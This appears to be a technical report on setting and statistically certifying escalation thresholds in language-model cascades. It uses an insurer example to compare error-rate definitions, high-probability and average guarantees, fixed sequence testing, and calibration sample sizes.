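# Statistical guarantees for escalation thresholds in language model pipelines

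## Escalation thresholds and the error rates a guarantee can bound

An escalation threshold is a cut-off on a confidence score in a pipeline of language models. A cheap model answers each query first, and the pipeline computes a score that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the cheap model's answer. Otherwise, the query goes to a stronger model or to a person. The threshold determines both what the pipeline costs to run and how many wrong answers get through. Researchers have developed ways to set it on labelled data so that the error rate stays under a limit the user picks in advance. The meanings of "the error rate" and "stays under" vary considerably between methods.

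A *cascade* is an ordered series of models that works this way. People build cascades mainly to save money, although accuracy can rise too. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades drawn from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades raised mean test accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over picking a single model. Allowing more than two models brought no further gain in mean accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, so two models are enough for a running example.

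Suppose an insurer uses language models to answer policyholders' questions. A small model drafts an answer, and the pipeline gives the draft a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold of 0.8. If the draft scores 0.91, the pipeline *accepts* it and sends it to the policyholder. If it scores 0.62, the pipeline passes the question to a large model, which is called *escalation* or *deferral*. The large model may have a threshold of its own. If its answer scores below that threshold, the pipeline can escalate again, to a clerk, or *abstain*, which means that the policyholder gets no answer. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) studies a small model, a large model and a human expert in sequence, and uses "abstention" for the hand-over to the expert. This report calls that hand-over escalation.

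The score may be the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a similar number. A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of being right. Language models tend to be overconfident, by an amount that depends on the subject and the format of the question. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) points out that a plain confidence threshold has no formal tie to an error rate. To learn how scores relate to errors, the insurer needs a *calibration set* of past questions whose answers its staff have marked right or wrong, and which were not used to build the models or the score. For any threshold, it can then measure *coverage*, the share of queries whose answers are accepted, and the *accepted-error rate* (*selective risk* in the literature), the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The insurer also sets a *target error*, written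 α, which is the highest error rate it will tolerate, say 5%.

### Why a threshold that looks good can miss

The obvious procedure is to start at a high threshold, lower it in steps while computing the accepted-error rate on the calibration set, and keep the lowest threshold at which that rate is still 5% or less. Lower thresholds send fewer questions to the large model, so the lowest one costs the least. Suppose the search stops at a threshold that accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration questions, and 30 of those 600 have wrong answers, for an accepted-error rate of exactly 5%.

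But 30 is a count from one sample. If the true accepted-error rate at this threshold were 5.5%, a sample of 600 accepted answers would still contain 30 or fewer errors about one time in three, and if it were 6%, about one time in six. The search makes the problem worse because it tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes. A threshold whose true rate is slightly above the limit passes only when its sample happens to contain fewer errors than expected. Because of this selection, the error rate that the insurer measures at its chosen threshold tends to be lower than the true rate.

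In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often this causes a miss when language models judge summaries and an error is a verdict that differs from the majority of human annotators. They set a target of 90% agreement and split the data at random 1,000 times, using 500 labelled examples for calibration each time. Taking the smallest threshold whose observed disagreement fell below 10% met the target in 47.5% of splits with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, 54.7% with Mistral-7B and 79.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo. A rule that aims exactly at the limit should be expected to miss it about half the time. When they instead accepted a threshold only after a statistical test, with a tolerated failure rate of 10%, a cascade of all three judges met the target in 90.8% of splits. The cascade covered 55.7% of the examples, slightly fewer than the 57.7% covered with the untested GPT-4-turbo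 threshold.

The comparison is imperfect because the tested rule ran on a cascade and the untested one on single judges, and because Jung and colleagues measured success on a finite test sample, which is itself noisy. The models are also old, but a newer model would not fix the problem, because the misses come from picking the threshold that looks best on a noisy sample, which happens with any model. Taking the scores at face value did no better in the same experiment. A threshold of 0.9, chosen on the assumption that a score of 0.9 means 90% agreement, met the target in 42.0% of splits for GPT-4-turbo and in none for the cascade.

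Some systems still choose thresholds in this untested way. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks four systems that use cascades to filter large document collections. One of them, Task Cascade, sets each threshold to the lowest value at which the observed agreement on a development sample reaches the target, with no separate calibration step. Another, BARGAIN, keeps a threshold only if it passes a sequential test. (*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Task Cascade with an accuracy guarantee.) Systems with and without such a test both report a threshold and a target accuracy, so a buyer who sees only those two numbers cannot tell whether the threshold was tested.

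### Where the guarantees come from

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than language models. Fanconi and van der Schaar trace the idea to Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep learning. Given a trained network and any score that ranks its answers, their algorithm looks for a threshold that keeps the accepted-error rate below a chosen level with a chosen probability. On the image collection ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the network's five best guesses would miss the right label at most 2% of the time, while the network still answered for almost 60% of the images. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, extended the approach from plain errors to any loss that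 can only shrink as the output becomes more cautious, using the tolerance regions that statisticians had studied since the 1940s. The first version of Learn then Test appeared later in 2021. It treats the choice of a threshold as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once, so the loss no longer has to move in only one direction. The fuller text is Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), *Learn then Test*, and the journal version, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2025), *Learn Then Test*, appeared in the Annals of Applied Statistics. In August 2022, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bounded the error on average instead, building on conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators had developed since the late 1990s. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction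 that improves on the 2022 procedure.

### Four error rates from the same 1,000 queries

Suppose the insurer runs its cascade on 1,000 new questions. The small model keeps 600 and gets 30 of them wrong. The other 400 go to the large model, which has no threshold here, so it answers them all and gets 100 wrong. Suppose also that the large model would have gotten 20 wrong among the 600 questions the small model kept. The insurer can report any of the following.

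| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error rate of the small model | 30 / 600 | 5% |
| Error contribution of the small model | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Error rate of the whole system | (30 + 100) / 1,000 | 13% |
| Excess over always using the large model | 13% − (20 + 100) / 1,000 | 1 percentage point |

All four rates describe the same afternoon's work. A guarantee of "at most 5%" would be true of the small model's accepted-error rate, its error contribution, and the excess, but false of the system's error rate.

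The *accepted-error rate* is the chance that an answer picked at random from the accepted ones is wrong. It is the rate to bound when somebody will act on each accepted answer without checking it further. Jung and colleagues give a guarantee of this form, covering how often a judge's verdict agrees with people when the judge was confident enough to deliver one. The selective classification example in Learn then Test also has this form.

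The *error contribution* has the same numerator as the accepted-error rate but a larger denominator. It equals the accepted-error rate times the coverage, here 5% times 60%, or 3%. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, describe a stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong, which gives an accepted-error rate of 20% but an error contribution of 2%. An insurer that wanted reliable answers but bounded the contribution at 5% could approve such a stage, even though one in five of the answers it sent out would be wrong. An insurer that only needed to limit the contribution to 5% but bounded the accepted-error rate at 5% instead would still meet its goal, because coverage cannot exceed 100%, but it would pay for more escalation than necessary. With 1,000 questions, a 5% contribution limit allows up to 50 wrong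 answers from the small model, whereas a 5% accepted-error limit may allow only 30 at the insurer's threshold, which accepts 600 questions.

The contribution is still useful because it measures how many errors a stage adds to the total, and the contributions of several stages can be summed. For a single model, it also never increases when the threshold rises, since a stricter threshold can remove wrong answers from the accepted set but cannot add any. The accepted-error rate, however, can rise with the threshold. If the insurer raises its threshold and the next few drafts to drop out are correct, the share of errors among the remaining drafts goes up.

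A guarantee on accepted answers can leave out some of the answers that users receive. In the cascade of Sun and colleagues, when no stage is confident enough, a fixed rule returns the most confident answer available, and these fallback answers don't count toward the risk that the guarantee limits. Dou and colleagues bound the probability that the cascade accepts an answer and the answer is wrong, and they too leave fallback answers without a guarantee. The insurer's large model answers 400 questions without having to clear any threshold. If those answers count as fallback, the accepted errors come to 3% of all questions, while policyholders receive wrong answers to 13%. Sun and colleagues separately report accuracy over all delivered answers, and anyone who uses their method should do the same.

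A promise to policyholders about the service as a whole must bound the *error rate of the whole system*, which is also the rate that the small model's threshold affects least. Of the 130 errors in the example, 100 happen after escalation. The large model errs on a quarter of the questions that reach it, because the small model has kept most of the easy ones. Even if the insurer escalated every question, 12% of the answers would be wrong, so it can't reach a 10% target by sending more questions to the large model. When a target is out of reach for a given system, Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, returns no threshold. To reach 10%, the insurer would have to put a threshold on the large model too and let the cascade abstain, or pay for clerks.

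The *excess over always using the large model* suits an operator that has already decided the large model is good enough and now wants the same quality for less. He and colleagues treat matching the large model's quality as a separate question from accuracy against the truth. If E is the share of all queries on which the cascade's final answer differs from the large model's, and Δ is the large model's error rate, then the cascade's true error rate is at most Δ + E. Its excess over the large model is therefore at most E, because the two are right or wrong together wherever they give the same answer.

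In the insurer's case Δ is 12%. E depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. On the 600 questions, the small model makes 30 mistakes and the large model 20. Their answers therefore differ on at least 10 questions, if the small model repeats all 20 of the large model's mistakes word for word, and on at most 50, if they have no mistakes in common. This puts E between 1% and 5%, while the true excess is 1 point. The bound can be loose because it counts every disagreement against the cascade, including those where the small model was right.

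Measuring disagreement with the large model is practical because the insurer needs only more calls to that model, and no staff time for marking answers. The danger is that people then report agreement as accuracy. Hou and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a whole cascade as one minus the coverage times the error rate of the accepted answers, with the large model's output as the reference. With the insurer's 60% coverage and 5% error rate, this formula gives 97%, but the true accuracy is 87%. The formula treats every escalated question as correctly answered, which holds when "correct" means matching the large model's output but fails for the 100 questions the large model got wrong. He and colleagues note that turning a guarantee about agreement into one about truth requires an upper bound on the large model's own error rate, which an observed gap in accuracy between the two systems does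 not supply.

### With high probability, on average, and for one query

After choosing which error rate to bound, the insurer must also choose the kind of bound. The calibration set is a random sample, so a different sample would have led to a different threshold with a different true error rate. Guarantees differ in how they account for this variation.

A *high-probability guarantee* limits the chance of a bad draw. Let R be the true error rate at the threshold that the procedure picks. The guarantee is that

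P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over draws of the calibration set, and δ is the *failure probability*. To *certify* a threshold is to show by a valid statistical test that it meets α in this sense. Picture a hundred insurers with the same customers and the same models, each of which draws its own calibration set and runs the same procedure with α at 5% and δ at 10%. On average at least 90 of them end up with a threshold whose true error rate is 5% or lower. The rest may miss, and δ puts no limit on how badly. Nor can any one insurer tell which group it belongs to: its threshold has a fixed true error rate, above 5% or not, and the 90% describes the procedure that produced it. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ; Geifman and El-Yaniv used 0.1% in their experiments.

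An *average guarantee* is weaker. It keeps the expected error at or below α, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation covers both the calibration data and the future query. If half of the hundred insurers had true error rates of 3% and the other half 7%, the average would be 5% and the guarantee would hold, even though fifty insurers exceeded the limit. Real spreads are usually smaller. In one test of conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of diseased tissue that an image model misses, calibrated on 1,000 images, and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Some of that variation came from the test samples, which held only 781 images each, but with a mean so close to the limit, many splits must have exceeded it.

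An insurer that calibrates once, uses the resulting threshold for a year and signs a contract with a 5% error ceiling should choose a high-probability guarantee. With an average guarantee, it could do everything correctly and still have a nearly even chance of breaching the contract from the first day. An average guarantee suits a software firm that calibrates separately for several hundred clients and answers for the total number of errors, because its good and bad calibration draws offset one another. A high-probability bound for every client would make the firm's thresholds stricter than it needs and send more calls to the large model. Published methods differ in which kind of guarantee they offer, so two methods with the same α are not necessarily comparable. Jung and colleagues and He and colleagues give high-probability guarantees, while Sun and colleagues give an average one.

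Neither kind of guarantee bounds the chance of error on a particular policyholder's question. Suppose that 40 of the 600 accepted questions concern damage abroad, and that the small model gets 20 of these wrong and 10 of the other 560. The accepted-error rate is still 5% overall, but it is 50% for questions about damage abroad. For conformal prediction sets, which list the plausible answers to a query, Dou and colleagues cite results showing that no method can guarantee 5% for each query without further assumptions about the data. Thresholds face a similar difficulty, because a calibration set seldom contains the same question twice and so cannot show how often the model fails on it. It is therefore a mistake to present a 5% guarantee of either kind to a customer as the chance that the answer on the screen is wrong.

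### What the calibration set must share with the future

Each of these guarantees assumes that the calibration queries represent future queries. Formally, this usually means that they must be *exchangeable*: the joint distribution of the calibration queries and the future query does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but it fails if, for example, the calibration queries come from a quiet April and the later ones come from the week after a storm. Any such difference between the data used to set the threshold and the data it is applied to is called a *distribution shift*.

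The models must also not be trained on the calibration data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* assumes exchangeability conditional on the model's training data, with the trained model held fixed. If the insurer fine-tuned the small model on the same answers that its staff had marked, the model would do better on those than on new questions, and the threshold would come out too low. The training data may otherwise come from anywhere, but the calibration and test data must have the same distribution, as Bates and colleagues remark. For the high-probability methods, software guides such as *Risk Control*, in the documentation of the Python library MAPIE, give the stricter condition that the data be independent draws from one distribution.

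He and colleagues make no assumptions about future queries. Their cascade filters a document collection that is complete before calibration starts, and they draw the calibration sample from it at random. This makes the sample representative whatever the documents are like. But the guarantee covers only that collection, and a new one needs a new calibration sample.

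## Finding the lowest threshold that passes a statistical test

Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, searches for the lowest acceptable threshold by running a series of hypothesis tests on the calibration set.

1. Before looking at the marked answers, the insurer sets α and δ and writes down a finite list of candidate thresholds, or *grid*.
2. For each candidate it states a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the data would have to refute: at this threshold, the true error rate exceeds α.
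3. It computes a *p-value* for each null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, at most a 1% chance of being 0.01 or less, and so on. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the threshold meets the target.
4. It corrects for the number of tests and certifies the thresholds whose null hypotheses the corrected tests reject.

The correction has to limit the *family-wise error rate*, which is the chance of certifying at least one threshold whose true error rate exceeds α. If that chance is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified threshold meets the target. The insurer can then choose any of them, even by comparing their costs on the same calibration data. It will usually choose the lowest, and it can move to a stricter certified threshold later without a new test. But if a search fails, the insurer can't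 keep trying new grids until one succeeds, because the correction doesn't account for the extra tests.

### A p-value for accepted answers

Take one threshold from the grid, and suppose that it accepts m calibration answers, of which k are wrong. If the calibration questions are independent draws from one population, each accepted answer is wrong with the same probability R, the true accepted-error rate. The count k then follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R. The p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if R were exactly α:

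p = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

The null hypothesis includes every error rate R above α, and low error counts become less likely as R rises. So if c is the largest count with a p-value of at most u, the chance of seeing c or fewer errors under the null hypothesis is at most P(Bin(m, α) ≤ c), which is at most u. The number m is also random because it depends on which questions are in the sample, so Geifman and El-Yaniv prove the bound for each possible m and then average over m. To test the error contribution instead, the insurer uses the same formula with m equal to the size of the whole calibration set.

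The same test can be written as a confidence bound. The *Clopper-Pearson upper bound*, published in 1934, is the highest error rate b at which the probability of k or fewer errors among m answers is at least δ. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. Since P(Bin(m, b) ≤ k) falls as b rises, the bound is at or below α exactly when the p-value is at or below δ. The same thresholds therefore pass under both forms, but the bound is useful because it is a percentage that the insurer can compare directly with its target.

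The insurer's untested threshold from earlier, with 30 errors among 600 accepted answers, has a p-value of about 0.55 against the 5% target. With δ at 10%, the threshold would pass only if there were at most 22 errors among those 600 answers, or 3.7%.

### Four thresholds tested in order

Suppose the insurer first tries the method on a small pilot, with α and δ both at 10% and four thresholds in the grid.

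| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | p-value | Upper bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0.042 | 7.4% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 0.053 | 8.6% |
| 0.85 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.058 | 9.1% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 0.254 | 11.6% |

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides δ by the number of tests. With four tests, each threshold that misses the target has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one such threshold passes is at most 10%. But every p-value in the table is above 0.025, so the insurer cannot certify any threshold.

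*Fixed sequence testing* tests the thresholds in an order set in advance, here from strict to lax, and compares each p-value with the full δ. It stops at the first failure and certifies every threshold before it. The thresholds 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 pass and 0.80 fails, so the insurer sets its threshold at 0.85, which accepts 100 of the pilot answers.

The pilot can't show, at the confidence the insurer asked for, that a threshold of 0.80 keeps the error below 10%. That threshold may well be good enough, and someone going by the observed error alone would have chosen it, because its observed error was 8%.

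The four tests can each be run at the full 10% level without correction. A threshold is bad if its true error rate exceeds α. Which bad threshold comes first depends on the population and the testing order, not on the calibration sample. Because the search stops at the first failure, it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test. That test has at most a δ chance of passing, so the chance of certifying any bad threshold is at most δ, and it is zero if no threshold is bad.

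Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the family-wise error rate equals the chance that this one test passes. When its p-value is close to uniformly distributed, the procedure uses nearly all of the failure probability the user allowed, whereas the Bonferroni correction typically uses much less.

Jung and colleagues use the same procedure for their model judges, with the Clopper-Pearson bound. They prove that the bound holds at any single threshold, then apply it to the selected threshold, even though they chose that threshold using the same data. That step needs the argument about the first bad threshold. The argument applies because their selection rule requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, so their guarantee holds.

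### When the order is a poor one

The proof assumes nothing about how the error rate changes from one threshold to the next. It also does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers. The shape of the error curve affects only the *power* of the search, its ability to find thresholds that meet the target.

Suppose the small model is most confident on questions about an old tariff, which it answers from outdated documents. The strictest thresholds accept mostly these answers, so their error rates are high. Lower thresholds also accept many correct answers, which brings the error rate below the target. A search from strict to lax fails at the strict end and stops before reaching these lower thresholds. The insurer ends up with no threshold, or a needlessly strict one, but its guarantee still holds. If the error rate mostly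 rises as the threshold falls, the search loses little, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues and Jung and colleagues recommend starting at the strict end. Small fluctuations in the error rate do no harm as long as the p-values stay below δ.

A very fine grid also makes fixed sequence testing more likely to stop early by chance, because every threshold has to pass before the search can continue. Extra thresholds don't change the level each p-value has to meet in fixed sequence testing, but they lower it under Bonferroni's correction. On a grid of 1,001 thresholds with δ at 10%, Bonferroni's correction would require each p-value to be below about 0.0001, so the insurer's 600 accepted answers could contain only 11 errors instead of 22.

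The choice between fixed sequence testing and Bonferroni's correction matters most with a few hundred labelled examples, because a large calibration set reduces the difference between their results. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 images and a grid of 1,001 thresholds to calibrate a model that lists the objects in a photograph. With a limit of 50% on the average share of false labels, the median list had six labels under fixed sequence testing and five under Bonferroni's correction.

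### The trap at the strict end

A search that starts with the strictest threshold can stop at the first test without certifying any threshold if the first one accepts too few answers. With m accepted answers, the p-value is at least (1 − α)^m, its value when all of them are correct. At a 10% target, 21 correct answers out of 21 give a p-value of 0.109, and 22 out of 22 give 0.098. A threshold that accepts only 21 answers therefore fails at a δ of 10%, even if all of them are correct.

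Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example of a starting value. This works only if enough calibration answers score that high, and an insurer can't assume they will when its confidence score is, for example, an average over several prompts.

A starting threshold that could pass the test may still fail because of a single error. If one of the 30 answers accepted at 0.95 in the pilot had been wrong, the p-value there would have been 0.18, and the search would have stopped without certifying any threshold. With the error counts at 0.90 and 0.85 unchanged at two and five, a search that began at 0.90 would have certified both.

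In the ImageNet experiment in Learn then Test, Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by removing every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. They used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation, with α at 15%, δ at 10% and 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1. At a 15% target, 25 accepted answers can pass even with one error, which gives a p-value of 0.093. Stricter targets need a higher cut-off. At 5%, 25 accepted answers with no errors give a p-value of 0.28, and the insurer would need at least 45 to pass.

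Dropping thresholds by their calibration counts also departs from the rule that the sequence must not depend on the calibration data. The effect should be small because the counts come from the scores, not the marks. The insurer can avoid it by scoring a separate batch of unmarked questions, which requires no staff time. It can then use those scores to estimate how many answers each threshold will accept, and fix the starting point from that estimate.

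### Several starting points and movable budgets

If the insurer suspects that the error rate dips somewhere in the middle of the grid, it can start several searches at different thresholds. In this *multi-start* version, each of s searches runs at level δ/s until its first failure. The proof applies to each search separately, and the chances of a mistake add up to at most δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention about 20 evenly spaced starting points as a possible choice. With a δ of 10%, each search would then run at a level of only 0.5%.

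On the pilot, adding a second start would have reduced the number of accepted answers from 100 to 30. With searches from 0.95 and 0.85 at 5% each, 0.95 passes, but 0.90 fails with a p-value of 0.053 and 0.85 fails with 0.058, so the insurer would have to use 0.95. Multi-start protects against a bad testing order, but when the score ranks answers well, it makes each test stricter without any benefit.

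The *graphical method*, which Bretz, Maurer and colleagues published in 2009 for medical statistics, provides such protection with less loss of statistical power. The user divides δ among the thresholds and draws weighted arrows between them. When a threshold passes the test at its current share of δ, that share moves along the arrows to thresholds that have not yet passed. A threshold that fails keeps its share. The user must fix the initial division and the weighted arrows before anyone sees the marks.

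Suppose the insurer had given 5% to the threshold 0.95 and 5% to 0.90, with arrows leading from each threshold to the next lower one. The threshold 0.95 passes because its p-value of 0.042 is below 0.05, and its 5% moves to 0.90. That threshold now has 10% and passes with a p-value of 0.053. The full 10% moves to 0.85, which passes with 0.058, and then to 0.80, where the search ends. The result is the same as with fixed sequence testing, but a failure at 0.95 would not have ended the search, because 0.90 had 5% of its own. Two separate searches from 0.95 and 0.90, each with 5%, would have certified only 0.95, because they cannot combine their shares and 0.053 is above 0.05.

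Fixed sequence testing is the special case of the graphical method in which the first threshold starts with all of δ and every arrow passes all of it to the next threshold. For a single model with a sensible score, anything more elaborate is hard to justify. The graphical method becomes more useful when the insurer must choose several thresholds together.

### Errors that come in degrees

Some mistakes are only partial. If a policyholder asks which documents to submit and the model lists four of the five, the insurer might record a loss of 0.2 instead of 1. The sum of such losses does not follow a binomial distribution, so the exact test no longer applies. For any loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the *Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value*, which takes the smaller of two bounds:

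p = min{ exp(−m · h(min(r, α), α)), e · P(Bin(m, α) ≤ ⌈m r⌉) }.

Here r is the average loss over the m accepted answers, ⌈m r⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number, and e is about 2.718. The function h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far the observed average lies from the target. The first bound comes from Hoeffding and the second from Bentkus.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the factor e is unnecessary, and dropping it gives the exact binomial test. With the factor left in, the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-values on the pilot data are 0.042, 0.143 and 0.157 at thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The search would stop at 0.90, and the insurer would accept 30 answers instead of the 100 it could accept using the exact test.

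Losses can also be negative. If the insurer wants to bound how many more errors the cascade makes than the large model would alone, it scores each question +1 when only the cascade is wrong, −1 when only the large model would have been wrong, and 0 otherwise. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a model given a user's context with the same model without it, so the loss is negative whenever the context helped. Earlier work set negative losses to zero, but this paper rescales both the loss and the target. If losses lie between a and b, it subtracts a from each and divides by b − a. With losses from −1 to 1, a target of 5% becomes 52.5%. The paper then applies Learn then Test as usual and reports speedups of more than 50% over previous approaches on all its tasks.

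Setting negative losses to zero sometimes works better than rescaling. If the insurer's small model makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 questions that the large model would have avoided, and avoids 20 that the large model would have made, its true excess error is 1%. Setting negative losses to zero raises the average loss to 3%, and about 250 marked questions with these rates would be enough to certify that it is below a target of 5%. Rescaling would require roughly 2,000, because the Hoeffding-Bentkus formula uses only the average of the rescaled losses and allows for the widest spread that this average permits, even though nearly all of them equal 0.5. With a target of 2%, however, the version without negative losses could never pass, while the rescaled one could, given enough data. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, helpful contexts made negative losses common, and discarding them removed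 much of the information available to the test.

### How two other algorithms handle many thresholds

Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the calibration examples by score and run a binary search instead of testing thresholds on a grid or in a fixed order. At each step, their algorithm takes the score of the middle remaining example as the threshold and computes the exact upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 1,000 examples, the search needs ten steps, so the algorithm computes each bound with a tenth of δ. This Bonferroni correction is much milder than one for all the thresholds because it only divides δ by the number of steps.

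Dividing δ by the number of search steps may be too weak a correction for the paper's proof to hold. The proof sketch treats each step as the test of a threshold fixed in advance, but after the first step the threshold depends on the results of earlier tests. A ten-step search can end at any of about 1,000 thresholds, and dividing δ by ten accounts only for the tests the search actually ran. This did no visible harm in the paper's experiments, where the error on held-out images stayed below the target in all 38 reported settings, with δ at 0.1%. However, each setting used a single split of the data, so the results can't show how often the method fails. Fixed sequence testing on a grid has a complete proof and is also less strict, as long as the thresholds are tested in a reasonable order.

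*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the testing approach to question answering with language models. It computes an upper bound on the accepted-error rate at each threshold, using either the Clopper-Pearson formula or a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed error rate. It then chooses the laxest threshold that qualifies, but the paper gives two definitions of qualifying that are not equivalent. Its formula requires the bound to meet the target at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, which is fixed sequence testing and needs no correction. Its practical instructions require the bound to meet the target only at the chosen threshold.

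Following the instructions literally loses the guarantee, because the search can skip over failures and every bad threshold in the grid gets its own chance to pass. If ten thresholds each had a true error rate just above the target and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed at a δ of 10% would be about 65%. Real tests overlap heavily, so the true chance would be lower, but it isn't guaranteed to stay at or below 10%.

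The formula has the opposite problem, because "every stricter threshold" includes those that accept only one or two calibration answers. With one accepted answer and δ at 5%, the Clopper-Pearson bound is at least 95%, so no threshold qualifies unless many answers tie for the best score. COIN users should use the formula but start from a threshold that accepts enough answers.

The insurer's 600 accepted answers show how much the choice of bound and correction matters. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a threshold passes if the number of errors is no higher than this:

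| Bound and correction | Errors allowed among 600 |
|---|---|
| Observed error rate, no test | 30 |
| Exact binomial, fixed sequence | 22 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus, fixed sequence | 20 |
| Exact binomial, search of Geifman and El-Yaniv on 1,000 examples | 17 |
| Exact binomial, Bonferroni over 1,001 thresholds | 11 |
| Hoeffding's inequality alone, fixed sequence | 3 |

The last row is surprising compared with the results in *COIN*. Wang and colleagues tested five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the question sets CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. They set δ at 5%, used half the data for calibration and averaged over 100 random splits. They measured power as the share of correct answers that the threshold accepts. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA and a 15% target, the Clopper-Pearson version had a power of 0.85, against 0.49 for conformal alignment, an earlier method that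 trains a separate model to predict which answers are right. With Vicuna-13B on the same questions and a 25% target, however, the Hoeffding version had a power of 0.92 and the Clopper-Pearson version only 0.79.

Hoeffding's bound is never below the Clopper-Pearson bound, so on any split the Clopper-Pearson version accepts every answer that the Hoeffding version accepts, and possibly more. The Hoeffding version's higher reported power comes from the scoring used by Wang and colleagues, who record a power of zero for any split in which the error on the test half exceeds the target. The Clopper-Pearson version works close to the target, where noise in the test half alone can push the measured error above it. By a rough normal approximation, this would happen in about 12% of splits for a threshold that only just passes at a δ of 5%, which is close to the gap between 0.92 and 0.79. An insurer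 that wants to avoid unnecessary escalation should use the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Wang and colleagues' error results are also limited evidence for the guarantee. They report that the average test error stayed below the target, even when they used only a tenth of the data for calibration. But a high-probability guarantee limits the share of calibration sets that lead to an error above the target, and a mean and standard deviation over 100 splits do not show that share.

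## How many labelled examples are needed, and which

The binomial test puts a floor under the size of the calibration set. Even without a single error, n accepted answers give a p-value of (1 − α)^n, so a threshold can pass only if (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 10%, the right-hand side is 21.9, which gives the earlier minimum of 22 answers. For small α, the minimum is close to ln(1/δ)/α, which is 2.3/α when δ is 10% and 3/α when δ is 5%. Halving the target error doubles the minimum, but halving δ from 10% to 5% adds only about 30%.

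Each error raises the number. The table gives the fewest accepted answers with which a single threshold can pass.

| α | δ | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If an insurer plans for exactly 22 accepted answers, the threshold passes only if all 22 are correct. Even if the true error rate were 5%, half the target, that would happen only 32% of the time. With 52 answers, the threshold would pass about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 130 answers.

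### From accepted answers to labels

If the insurer marks every question in a random sample, it has to divide these numbers by coverage. At a threshold that accepts 60% of questions, 45 accepted answers require 45 / 0.6 = 75 marked questions. A sample of 75 yields 45 accepted answers only on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain fewer, so marking 90 questions is safer. If a fixed sequence starts at a threshold that accepts only 10% of questions, the insurer needs 450 marked questions to pass the first test.

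The bound depends on the number of calibration points that the router sends to the simpler model, not on the size of the whole calibration set, and the two are easy to confuse. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which uses the same formula, gives an upper bound of 0.8% for 300 calibration points with no unsafe case, but 300 is the size of its whole calibration set. If the router sent only 60 of those points to the simpler model, the bound would be 3.8%.

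Dividing δ among several tests also raises the minimum number of accepted, error-free answers, but only slowly, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of δ. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) works out the case of ten fixed thresholds that share a δ of 10%. For a 10% target, each threshold needs at least 44 such answers, compared with 22 for a single test. For a 30% target, each needs at least 13. With 1,001 thresholds, the minimum for a 10% target would be 88.

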